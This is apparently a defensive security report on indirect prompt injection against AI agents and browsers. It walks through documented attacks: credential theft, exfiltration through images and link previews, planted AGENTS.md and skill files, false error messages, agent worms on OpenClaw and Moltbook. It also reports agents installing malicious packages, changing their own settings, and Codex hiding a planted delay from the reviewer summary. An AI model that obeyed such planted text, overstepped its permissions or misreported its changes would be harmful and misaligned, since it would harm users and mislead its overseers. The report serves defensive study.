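In another demonstration, crafted entries in a customer database made Salesforce's Einstein agent redirect customer contacts to a domain the attacker controlled. An attack like this need not send any data out during the session, so a monitor on outgoing traffic would have nothing to block. The company's own staff and software will send the data later, when they write to customers. An owner should therefore control changes to contact details, forwarding rules and payment details as strictly as outgoing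 messages.

In August 2026, Zenity demonstrated more attacks, this time on AI browsers, in which an agent reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft Edge among the affected products, and says the attacks could steal information and take over accounts. The demonstrations were staged, and reports of them give no success rates.

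In June 2026, LayerX, another security company, published a test of six AI browsers and extensions. Its researchers made a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and the user asked the agent to win. The last step sent the agent to an address that redirected to a private repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site where the user was logged in. The agent had to copy login credentials from a file there and submit them as its answer. All six did so. LayerX says this happened because the agents had accepted the game's rules in place of their usual ones.

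LayerX used a controlled account with the credentials in a plain text file. It doesn't say how many times it ran the test, so the result shows that each product could fail this way but not how often. LayerX lists OpenAI's browser as fixed, Anthropic's patch as failed and Perplexity's case as "closed / ignored", and says the other three vendors did not respond. LayerX sent the vendors its reports between October 2025 and January 2026, so the products may have changed since then.

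An agent has no reason to open a private repository to solve a puzzle, so its owner can intervene at that step. LayerX recommends that the browser ask the user before reading data in a logged-in account. Running the agent in a separate browser profile with no logins would also have stopped this theft, however the model interpreted the game.

### A forged click in place of planted text

An attacker may be able to start an agent without planting any text. Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic extension that lets the Claude model act in a user's browser. In late April 2026, LayerX found that the extension trusted any script running on claude.ai, even one from another extension. In May, Anthropic restricted outside callers to nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google Doc with its comments.

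Manifold Security then found that another extension could still start those tasks, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. Claude for Chrome begins a task when it detects a click on a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a person or a script produced a click, but the extension didn't check this record. Any other extension with permission to run scripts on claude.ai could create the button and click it.

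In the default mode, the user then had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other. Hexnode (2026) notes that Anthropic now calls the riskier mode "Skip all approvals", and that nobody had publicly reported a real attack by 16 July.

Manifold classifies the flaw as indirect prompt injection, but Anthropic wrote the prompt that runs, so the prompt contains no hostile text for a detector to find or for a model trained against injection to resist. Manifold showed only that the forged click starts the task. The Hacker News describes no step that would send the user's mail to the attacker.

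Manifold also found that the extension's side panel reads its permission mode from its address, where one setting turns off every approval. Only the extension can currently create that address, so an attacker would need another flaw to exploit this. Anthropic replied that the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. Manifold considers it safer to open the panel in the mode that asks for approval every time.

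Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July and found that both remained, and there was still no patch by 14 July. Manifold says the forged click can be fixed with a single line of code that rejects clicks made by scripts. Until they have a fixed version, users can reduce the risk by keeping approvals on and removing other extensions that can read or change data on claude.ai.

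### Closing the ways out

The firm's mail summariser has no tool for sending anything, but a hijacker could still use it to leak data if the program that displays its summaries loaded remote images. An owner therefore has to check the software around the agent as well as the agent's own tools.

The owner should turn off automatic loading of remote images wherever the agent's writing appears, including chat windows, emails and reports. Deleting images with a text filter is less reliable, because the filter must recognize every way of writing an image, and Microsoft's missed at least one. A safer display program displays only a few elements, such as paragraphs, headings and tables, and shows everything else as plain text.

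**Links and previews.** Many chat programs fetch a linked page as soon as a message appears, to show the page's title and picture. If a hijacked agent posts a link with private data in the address, the preview request sends that data to the attacker before anyone clicks. The owner should turn off previews for messages the agent writes. A warning before each click offers less protection, since a person can hardly tell a stolen token from the random-looking characters in many legitimate addresses.

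It is better if the model never writes an address. The software can number the documents it retrieves, and when the model cites document 3, the software inserts the link it stored for that document. An attacker may have written that link, but did so before the agent read any secrets, so the link can't contain them. The same method works for sending messages. The model returns "supplier 14", and the software looks up the address in a table the model can't change.

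If an attacker can see which address the agent opens, a little information can still escape through the model's choice among fixed addresses. With 64 addresses, each choice can reveal at most 6 bits, so leaking a 128-bit key would take at least 22 requests. Limiting the number of requests per task keeps this leak small.

When an agent sends email, the software should take the permitted recipients from the user's request or the firm's address book, and check every field that can hold an address, including CC and BCC. Calendar invitations and shared documents also send data to people, so they need the same check. Limiting an agent to replying to the sender doesn't make it safe, because the sender may be the attacker.

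Ordinary tool calls can leak data, even when the owner thinks of the tool as one for reading. A web search, a form, a bug report and a page request all send text written by the model to someone else's server. The software should refuse all network requests by default and permit only the specific ones the task needs.

These lists work only if the owner understands what each permitted service does with a request. Microsoft's policy allowed Teams so that the page could load images from Microsoft. The policy controlled which server the browser contacted, but not where that server sent the data next.

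Shared platforms pose a related problem, because the attacker can have an account there too. In Aim Labs' SharePoint chain, the attacker's site was on the same domain as the customers' own sites. If the firm allows every use of a file-sharing service, a hijacked agent may be able to save the invoices in the attacker's folder without contacting any other domain. Each entry on the list should therefore specify the account and the operation, such as "read files in the firm's own folder". Before adding a service, the owner should check whether it can fetch an outside address, store text where outsiders can read it, or send messages, because a service that can do any of these can leak data even if a trusted company runs it.

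### Attacks outside the laboratory

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly web snapshots, each covering two to three billion pages. Google searched for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and finished with a human review. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A smaller group was malicious and aimed at stealing data or destroying files. Detections of these malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

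Google gives no absolute numbers, so a rise of 32% could mean an increase from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive also leaves out most social media. Google found few attempts at data theft, and the example it shows is a site author's experiment. It saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 archive, some 1.2 billion addresses, and confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. Data from two other internet-scanning services brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of these instructions. The most common, with 3,504 instances, was an instruction to return random numbers. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser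 doesn't display, such as comments in the code.

They also tested whether models would obey, in 5,200 trials with 13 models. Compliance reached at most 8%, in smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. The instruction was only to return random numbers, so obeying it wasn't theft. An instruction that asks for a secret can succeed only if the agent has the secret and a way to send it.

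In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani presents malicious instructions that researchers at the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. One tells the agent to reveal an API key, another to delete files, and another to make a $5,000 payment. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using indirect prompt injection, but shows no agent that obeyed. Some of the ten read like jokes, such as an instruction to write a poem about corn. The API key instruction also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the term hacking competitions use for the hidden answer, so it may belong to an exercise. The payment instruction is harder to dismiss because it specifies the amount, the payment link and the buttons to press.

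The counts from these three searches are a poor guide to skilled attacks. All three searches looked for telltale phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. The EchoLeak email did not mention AI, and all three could have missed a web page written in the same way. They also covered only the web, not private email, where an attacker can choose a particular victim.

Criminals appear to be taking an interest in prompt injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Proofpoint saw people on closed forums developing, refining and advertising injection tools, some by subscription. In August, Cybersecurity Dive covered the same research in a report on AI hacking tools for sale. The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but not that the tools work or that anyone has stolen data with them.

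A successful theft might leave few signs. In EchoLeak, the browser's only unusual request went to Microsoft, and the answer on the screen did not mention the attacker's email. To detect a theft like this afterwards, an owner would need a record of everything that entered the agent's context and of the full address of every outgoing request, including requests made by the software that displays the agent's answers.

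## Stopping an agent from being tricked into running harmful code

An attacker who hijacks an agent through its ordinary tools can do only what those tools allow. But a program that the agent is tricked into running can do anything the agent's computer account can do, and it keeps running even if the model later detects the trick and refuses to continue. Coding agents are especially exposed because they routinely run commands, often on machines that hold credentials for other systems.

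The small firm's coding agent has a shell for running tests and a token for the repository. A stranger's text could lead an agent like this to run harmful code by five main routes:

| Route | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs code or a command that it read | A web page for OpenClaw, an email for Manus | Demonstrations |
| It installs a package or skill | Malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace | Attackers published them and people downloaded them |
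| It obeys an instruction file in its folder | A planted file in a Downloads folder | One file found in use, success rates from laboratory tests |
| It trusts a tool's description or output | A malicious tool server, false error messages | Demonstrations |
| It handles a stranger's bug report in a build pipeline | The Cline coding tool | A real unauthorised release |

### Commands in pages, emails and project notes

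McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026), working for the security company HiddenLayer, demonstrated the first route in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*. They asked OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on the user's own computer, to summarise a web page containing planted instructions that imitated the model's own reasoning. The model then called OpenClaw's general command tool, which downloaded a script from the researchers' server and ran it. OpenClaw did not ask for approval, and the script had full access to the computer because OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default.

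The script added a few lines to a file that OpenClaw loads into the model's instructions at the start of each chat. OpenClaw also acts on this file every 30 minutes. From then on, the agent regularly checked the researchers' server for new orders. One order made it send the researchers the API keys and tokens in its configuration. McCauley and colleagues give no success rate, but an attacker would need to succeed only once, since the added lines remain in later sessions.

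Manus, an agent that works on its own machine in the cloud, had a check for hidden instructions. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports how the research group Salt Labs got around it. In the first test, Manus recognised the instructions in an email and warned the user. The researchers concluded that Manus had begun to follow the instructions before the check interrupted it. They then sent a small piece of JavaScript in an obscure notation. Manus tried to decode the text by running it, and the warning appeared only after the code had run.

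The test proved that a stranger's email could run as a program on the server, but the code was a single harmless statement and the test involved no theft. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works. An agent that must decode something should use a tool that can only return text, so that a mistake about the content can't start a program.

An agent that reviews a stranger's code for security problems has to read the whole project, including any traps in it. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) describes a demonstration against Claude Code and Codex by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. Its researchers added a few files to a widely used mapping library. They used the README, the project's introductory note, to recommend a script as a routine security check. When a user asked the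 agent to test the project's security, it ran the script, which started a hidden program.

Both agents were in modes where a classifier approves the commands it considers safe and the user is asked only about the rest (auto mode in Claude Code). The researchers wrote the trap for one Claude model, and it worked unchanged on two newer ones and on GPT-5.5. In some runs, the newer models detected that the hidden program didn't match its supposed source code but still ran it.

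The Hacker News gives no success rate, but reports of similar tests do. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports that planted setup steps led agents to send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases. In *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, Constantin (2026) reports that a researcher got Claude Code to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic replied that this behaviour was by design. Both figures are maximums, so the average rates could be much lower.

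### Packages and skills

Developers build much of their software from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code from public libraries such as npm for JavaScript. Many packages run a script during installation, so an agent that installs one may run a stranger's code before it can read any of it. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes a 2025 demonstration in which the coding agent Cursor blocked a command planted in a bug report but installed a malicious package from a proposed code change.

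An attacker can sometimes exploit text that a website already publishes instead of planting their own. Many websites now publish guidance for agents in files called llms.txt. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers checked 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and found 120 where these files named packages or domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded test packages that would contact them when installed. Agents working inside real companies installed the packages. The first contact from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed.

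A skill is a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads for a kind of task. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* describes it as a folder containing an instruction file and any scripts, reference documents or templates the author adds. A malicious skill can therefore contain harmful code or just instruct the agent to fetch some.

Attackers have used skills against real users. Anyone with a GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, and McCauley and colleagues found no way to tell an official skill from a malicious one. Levi audited the marketplace on 1 February 2026 and found nine malicious skills from a single attacker, with about 6,880 downloads in total. Two days later, McCauley and colleagues reported skills that directed OpenClaw to download and run Atomic Stealer, a program that collects passwords and personal data from Apple computers.

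gu-log's *From Magic to Malware* (2026), a summary of an investigation by the password-manager company 1Password, puts the number of skills that reportedly spread Mac malware in the hundreds. Their authors had presented the malware as a "prerequisite" to install first. These three counts may overlap, and a download doesn't prove that an agent ran the code, so the number of victims is unknown.

### Instruction files

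A coding agent looks in its working folder for a file of standing instructions, such as how to run the project's tests. Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. The agent gives this file more weight than an ordinary document, so anyone who can write it has some control over the agent.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer in October. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. A coding agent working in that folder tried to install a malicious npm package called function-color, but Forever's software blocked the installation.

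Nobody knows how the file got there, but Forever points out that a website can save a file to Downloads without a click. It adds that operating systems prompt the user before running a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, the news site BleepingComputer confirmed that a web page could save a harmless file this way. About half of Forever's customers run agents in Downloads at least sometimes.

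Forever then reproduced the attack. Codex changed its own settings and installed the package in more than 90% of attempts when given any task in a folder with the file. Most of these attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would also run the attacker's command.

Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different file for it. They asked Claude Code to change a setting so that it would send its requests to a server they controlled. It made the change in about 50% of attempts. Each request then carried the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account.

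Help Net Security makes clear that the researchers wrote the token-stealing file themselves, and that the file on the customer's computer targeted Codex. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* instead attributes the token theft to the customer's file. The attack that Forever saw in use was a single failed attempt to install a package.

Both attacks required the agent to change its own settings, which a vendor could prevent. Forever's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is doing its job. That may be true of reading the file, but it doesn't rule out blocking changes to settings. McCauley and colleagues recommend a similar restriction for OpenClaw, based on the old security principle that a running program should not be able to modify its own instructions.

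Some project files can cause code to run without any decision by the model. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that the security company Check Point found a flaw in how Claude Code handled a project's settings file. A line in that file could run an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project. A fix is available, but attackers have used the same idea elsewhere. Google Cloud describes a configuration file in a folder named "coding-challenge" that made a code editor download and run a program when the user opened the folder. Security software did not detect the file for several days, and Google has linked the file to an attacker it tracks.

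### Tool descriptions and error messages

A tool's author writes the description that appears in the agent's prompt, so a malicious description can influence the model before the agent uses the tool. MCP servers are programs that supply tools, and Check Point found that a project file could attach a malicious one to Claude Code without warning the user. ETN reports that this flaw also has a fix. Check Point found security problems in 40% of the 10,000 MCP servers it examined, although a server with a flaw isn't necessarily malicious.

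Tools also return text that the agent can hardly ignore, such as error messages. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which one developer's agent depends on a server that somebody else runs. An attacker who controls the server can put false repair advice in its error messages. The agent needs those messages to find out what went wrong, so the agent's owner can't simply block them.

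Fu and colleagues built a small to-do application in four programming languages and asked an agent to repair a failing test. The attacker controlled only the server's replies. The researchers tried to induce ten unwanted actions, such as revealing the machine's network address, sending out a login key or installing a package. They used dummy secrets and destinations, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the action. They tested five models, running 15 trials for each combination of action, language and model. The attack succeeded in 2,845 of the 3,000 trials, or 94.8%.

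To measure the effect of placement, they put identical text in three places and made sure that the agent read it each time. This table shows the attack success rate over three of the unwanted actions:

| Where the agent read the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| An existing log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message after the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

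An owner who tests an agent only with planted documents could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

The 3,000 trials used a simple research program to run the models. When the models ran in commercial software, the attacks' success rate fell to 61.3% on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code. Every attempt to loosen file permissions or add a login key for the attacker failed on both products. But Codex installed the attacker's package in 93.3% of trials, and Claude Code did so in all of them. Fu and colleagues then reworded three of the attacks that had mostly failed, and success rates rose from 0–13.3% to 33.3–73.3%. At least some of the products' resistance had depended on the wording of the request rather than on what the action would do.

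A general warning in the agent's instructions that tool output might be unsafe gave little protection. Attacks still succeeded in 94.7% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. A detailed list of forbidden actions reduced these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of legitimate tasks that needed similar actions.

The overall figure of 94.8% calls for some caution because the application was tiny, nobody had to approve the agent's actions, and the ten attacks include mild ones such as revealing a network address. Fu and colleagues don't claim that the rates would be the same in production. The comparison of placements is more informative because only the location of the text changed.

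### A stranger's bug report in the build pipeline

A build pipeline is a set of automatic jobs that test, package and publish software. Some projects have added an agent to sort incoming bug reports, which GitHub calls issues. Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of installations, did so on 21 December 2025. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, the company's own account, describes how this exposed the keys to its releases:

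1. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and a Claude agent with access to a shell would read it. An attacker could put instructions in the issue's title.
2. The job's token could read Cline's code but not change it. However, the job shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the job that published a new version each night.
3. An attacker who ran code in the first job could replace files in the cache, and the nightly job would then run them.
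4. The nightly job held the tokens for publishing Cline.

Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, writes in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that those tokens could also publish the main releases. He tested the first step on a copy of the repository, where the agent ran his command every time. He reported the flaw on 1 January, but Cline acted only after he published it on 9 February. The company removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

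On 17 February, an unknown person used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. It was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Rizwan says that the release contained no malicious code, but someone with the same token could have published some.

The evidence for how the attacker got the token is less direct. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with Cline's cache between 31 January and 3 February, but he couldn't confirm that the tampering started with the issue job. A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test before he announced it, then used the prompt injection to steal the secrets.

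Cline had followed common advice by giving the job a token that couldn't change code, but the shared cache still let the job influence what the company published. A pipeline's owner therefore has to check the token's permissions and everything one job can leave behind for another.

### Choosing the defences

The first defence to put in place is a sandbox, because it helps whichever route the attacker uses. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials running code can reach. It can be a set of operating-system restrictions, as when Claude Code runs on a user's own computer, or a full virtual machine, which Anthropic uses for its Claude Cowork agent. Willison points out that credentials can't leak from a sandbox if they never enter it. If OpenClaw's keys had been elsewhere, HiddenLayer's script would have found none to send. If a test needs a credential,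 Willison advises using one for a non-production account with a strict spending limit.

The sandbox should start with no network access. HiddenLayer's attack and the Atomic Stealer skills both depended on downloading a program, which this would have prevented. An owner can then permit specific addresses, such as a library of approved packages, after checking that none can be used to leak data, as Microsoft Teams was in EchoLeak. Willison notes that Anthropic had overlooked a way to leak data through the file service at Anthropic's own address.

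Owners should also pin packages, fixing the exact version of each one so that a new release can't be installed unnoticed. A developer who had pinned an earlier version of Cline would not have received the tampered one. Waiting a few days before adopting any new release would also have avoided it, since Cline withdrew the bad version after eight hours. Neither precaution would help against function-color, which went undetected for about two years. A person should therefore approve each new package and check its name against a trusted source, because an agent may have got the name from a faulty document.

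Instruction files and skills need the same review as code. A person should read every line before an agent loads the file, and the agent should not be able to edit it or change its own settings. The firm should start its coding agent only in a project folder, never in Downloads, and check any copied repository for instruction files first. Reviewing these files takes time whenever one changes, but most projects have few of them. If someone finds a planted file after an agent has run, Forever advises replacing the login token, because a stolen one may still work.

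In a build pipeline, a job that reads strangers' text should have no shell, no token with write access and no access to publishing secrets. It should also share no cache with a job that has any of these. The agent could return one label from a fixed list, such as "bug" or "question", and ordinary software could apply it. Cline went further and removed its sorting agent. It also replaced its permanent npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular pipeline run.

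### Separate permissions for each agent

Some jobs require a permission that an attacker could misuse. An agent repairing a program must be able to change its source code, and a sandbox that allows the repair also allows a harmful change to the same files. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) proposes dividing the job among several agents with different permissions. The paper's system, CapScope, draws on the idea of capabilities that Hardy proposed for his compiler.

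Suppose a developer asks for a repair to a login system whose tests are failing. CapScope works as follows:

1. Before any agent opens the project's files, a model receives only the request and a list of file names. It predicts which files and commands the job will need.
2. Ordinary software checks the prediction and turns it into an upper limit on permissions, stored outside the model's context.
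3. A coordinating agent asks one agent to run the tests and another to edit the code. The software gives each of them only permissions that fall within the upper limit.
4. The software checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

An attacker might plant a test that prints a false notice about replacing the login system's signing key. If the agent running the tests responds by trying to insert the attacker's key, the software blocks the call because that agent can't write to the source code. The agent that edits the code has write access, but it hasn't read the test output.

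Formally, a capability is a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is a kind of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test of the call's details, such as whether a file lies in a certain folder. A call with details *a* goes ahead only if the agent has a capability whose effect matches the tool's and for which φ(*a*) is true. A new agent can receive (*e*, φ′) only if the upper limit contains some (*e*, φ) such that φ′(*a*) implies φ(*a*) for every *a*, so its permission can be no wider than the one in the upper limit.

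Bouras and colleagues tested the design on five small Python repair tasks. They planted instructions in a README, an AGENTS.md file, a skill, a source comment or the test output, and ran each set-up 75 times. The unwanted actions were plausible within the project, such as writing to a file.

| Permissions | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
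| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One set for the whole task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, a separate set for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference, because the attacks used ordinary actions that weren't on it. Limiting permissions to those the task needed helped somewhat, but all the agents still shared those permissions. CapScope's separate permissions prevented most of the remaining attacks. The agents were still easy to fool, since they attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs.

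The mean time more than doubled with the added limits, partly because agents kept retrying calls the software had blocked. Five runs reached the 15-minute time limit, which raised the mean; the median was 208 seconds. In two of the seven failed repairs, the initial prediction had left out a permission the repair needed. A person could have approved that permission, but the test allowed no human approval.

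All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. The coordinating agent usually reads that file, and text planted there can influence which permissions it requests for the other agents. The results come from one model and a few small repairs. The researchers also used the same planted instructions against every set-up, so an attacker who knew how CapScope worked might do better.

### What gets past a sandbox

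A sandbox can't prevent misuse of the accounts and data the agent has inside it. Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks*, a vendor's assessment, notes that code on Manus can run with full administrator rights and the agent can connect to services such as GitHub and the payment company Stripe. An attacker who takes over the cloud machine may therefore be able to use those accounts without reaching the user's own computer. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes how planted text could make Manus open its code editor to the public internet without anyone confirming the step. The editor's password was in a file on the same machine.

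NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a container, which separates it from the host computer's files and network. Even so, *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent* (bdtechtalks) reports a successful injection against the agent inside.

Harmful code can also leave a sandbox as part of the agent's normal work. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which Codex, with internet access turned off, worked on a small program. The researchers had added a malicious library to the project. During set-up, the library wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions to insert a five-minute delay into the program and leave the change out of the summary for reviewers. Codex followed both instructions. A reviewer who relied on the summary could have unknowingly approved the delay, which would then take effect wherever the program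 ran.

OpenAI responded that the attack added little to the risk of using a compromised library. That objection is fair in this test, because the library would have been part of the finished program anyway. The attack matters more if the compromised package is a testing tool that developers don't ship with the program, since the agent can then put harmful code into the program itself.

Fu and colleagues showed that a harmful change can affect other agents too. In their experiment, a hijacked agent wrote the attacker's instruction into a new test file. A fresh agent that shared no memory with the first ran the test, obeyed the instruction and wrote another such file. The chain continued for all five rounds with each of three models.

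Permission checks alone don't prevent this kind of spread. CapScope may allow an agent to run the project's tests, but the testing program runs whatever code the project contains. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend a sandbox as well.

Staff at the small firm should review the changed lines rather than rely on the coding agent's summary. They should look first at files that can run automatically or direct an agent, such as package lists, build scripts, tests and instruction files. They should also run the new code for the first time in another sandbox without secrets, because the machine that publishes the firm's software probably holds the credentials the firm kept away from the agent.

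## Handling messages from other agents

The hijacked agent in Fu and colleagues' experiment spread its payload by leaving it in a test file for the next agent to find. A payload can also spread through messages. Agents that work together read each other's output, so a stranger who can't write to one agent directly may be able to write to another that sends it messages. The small firm's assistant, for example, exchanges messages with a supplier's ordering agent, and the firm can't control what that agent reads.

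A hijacked agent keeps its name, account and keys, so its messages still pass any check on who sent them. Other agents may act on those messages because earlier ones were reliable.

### Borrowed access

An agent with little access can gain more by asking another agent for help. Suppose the firm's mail summariser can only read mail and send messages to the bookkeeping agent, which can change supplier records and request payments. An attacker's email leads the summariser to report that a supplier has changed banks and to ask the bookkeeping agent to update the record. If the bookkeeping agent treats every request from another agent as the firm's own, it becomes a confused deputy, using its access on the attacker's behalf. It changes the account number, and the next payment goes to the attacker.

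These messages also undo some of the protection the firm gained by splitting its assistant into separate agents. If one agent can pass free text to another, the two together may have all three parts of the lethal trifecta, even if neither does alone. The owner should therefore repeat the inventory for the connected agents as a group.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, is a forum similar to Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. Many of its members were OpenClaw assistants with access to their owners' accounts and files. According to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, an agent joins when its owner installs a skill that suggests a check-in every 30 minutes. At each check-in, the agent downloads an instruction file from the site and follows it. Anyone who can post may therefore get text in front of many agents, and anyone who controls the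 instruction file can direct every agent that follows it.

In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) of the Simula laboratory in Oslo studied the forum's first 72 hours. They analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments, about 45% of the posts and 1% of the comments that the site then reported. They found that 506 of the posts (2.6%) contained instructions aimed at the agents reading them.

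Riegler and Gautam explain how they measured sentiment and grouped accounts, but not how they identified the 506 posts or how many they might have misclassified. The posts were also less varied than the total suggests. One account wrote 60 posts, nearly all identical, that asked agents to upvote them and follow a particular account. A different account wrote 17 (61%) of the 28 comments containing commands for agents to run. Tran (2026) writes in *Lessons from Moltbook* that one actor was responsible for most of the injection activity, but that share covers only the 28 comments, not the 506 posts.

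During the same few days, anyone could have impersonated any agent on the site. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports finding a database that people could read and change without logging in. It held about 1.5 million tokens that agents used to prove their identity, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, a few of which contained keys for other services. An attacker with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. Wiz also edited an existing post to show that an attacker could insert instructions into other agents' posts. Moltbook closed the last of these holes on 1 February, about three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

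Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly independently found the same flaw. In his example, reported in The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door*, an attacker could have used well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's agent on the site to promote a cryptocurrency scam in Karpathy's name.

Even without a stolen token, a person could pose as an agent. Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to tell an agent from a person running a script. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people bypassed the site's agent verification to run large spam and injection campaigns. Similarly, Riegler says the owners of the most manipulative accounts in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* had instructed them to behave that way.

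### How many agents obeyed

The 506 posts are evidence of attempts to manipulate agents. Riegler and Gautam call the techniques effective, but they did not measure whether any agent obeyed. Two security companies have since tried to measure this.

Zenity Labs published posts with a link to a harmless page and recorded the visits. In less than a week, the page received over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. These figures don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the posts. The number of addresses isn't a count of agents either, since an address may belong to a curious person and one agent may use several. Opening a link is a much smaller step than running a command. In Zenity Labs' own tests with GPT-5.2 and Claude models, agents largely ignored simple injections but were more responsive to stories about how agents work.

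In Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, a researcher reports "minimal success" in getting other agents to run a command, though some agents revealed their owners' first names and hobbies. The researcher saw no sign of attackers taking over agents in bulk, but could not reliably tell agents from people. Together, these tests suggest that some agents on Moltbook could be led to follow a stranger's link, but they don't show how many would have done something harmful.

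### Payloads that agents pass on

Controlled experiments can measure what happens after an agent accepts a payload. Researchers call a payload a worm if it makes each hijacked agent pass it to others. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits two early studies with showing that such worms were possible. Morris II used self-replicating prompts in AI email applications, and Prompt Infection spread instructions through direct messages between models. Both studies predate the recent growth of agents with persistent files and broad computer access.

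Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested a worm on unmodified OpenClaw software in an isolated network. They infected one agent themselves and let it talk to a second agent for up to eight turns, with up to three attempts. They counted a success only if the second agent did all of the following:

1. It wrote the payload into the instruction file that it loads at the start of each session.
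2. It carried out the payload's action after a restart.
3. It included the payload in its reply to an ordinary message.

The experiment covered three ways of delivering the payload, three harmful actions and five models, with 50 trials for each combination, or 2,250 in all. The attack succeeded in 63% of the trials. A separate test of 90 chains measured how far the worm travelled, up to a limit of five hops from one agent to the next.

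| How the infected agent delivered the payload | Attack success rate | Mean length of chain |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the attacker's web page | 51% | 4.1 hops |
| A recommendation to install a skill | 82% | 4.8 hops |
| The full text in a message | 55% | 3.0 hops |

Chains of agents passing on a payload were shortest when the agents had to write it out themselves, because the wording changed along the way. A coordinator's order might reach a later agent as a colleague's suggestion. A web page or skill stays the same however many agents recommend it, so owners should be especially wary of messages that ask an agent to fetch or install something.

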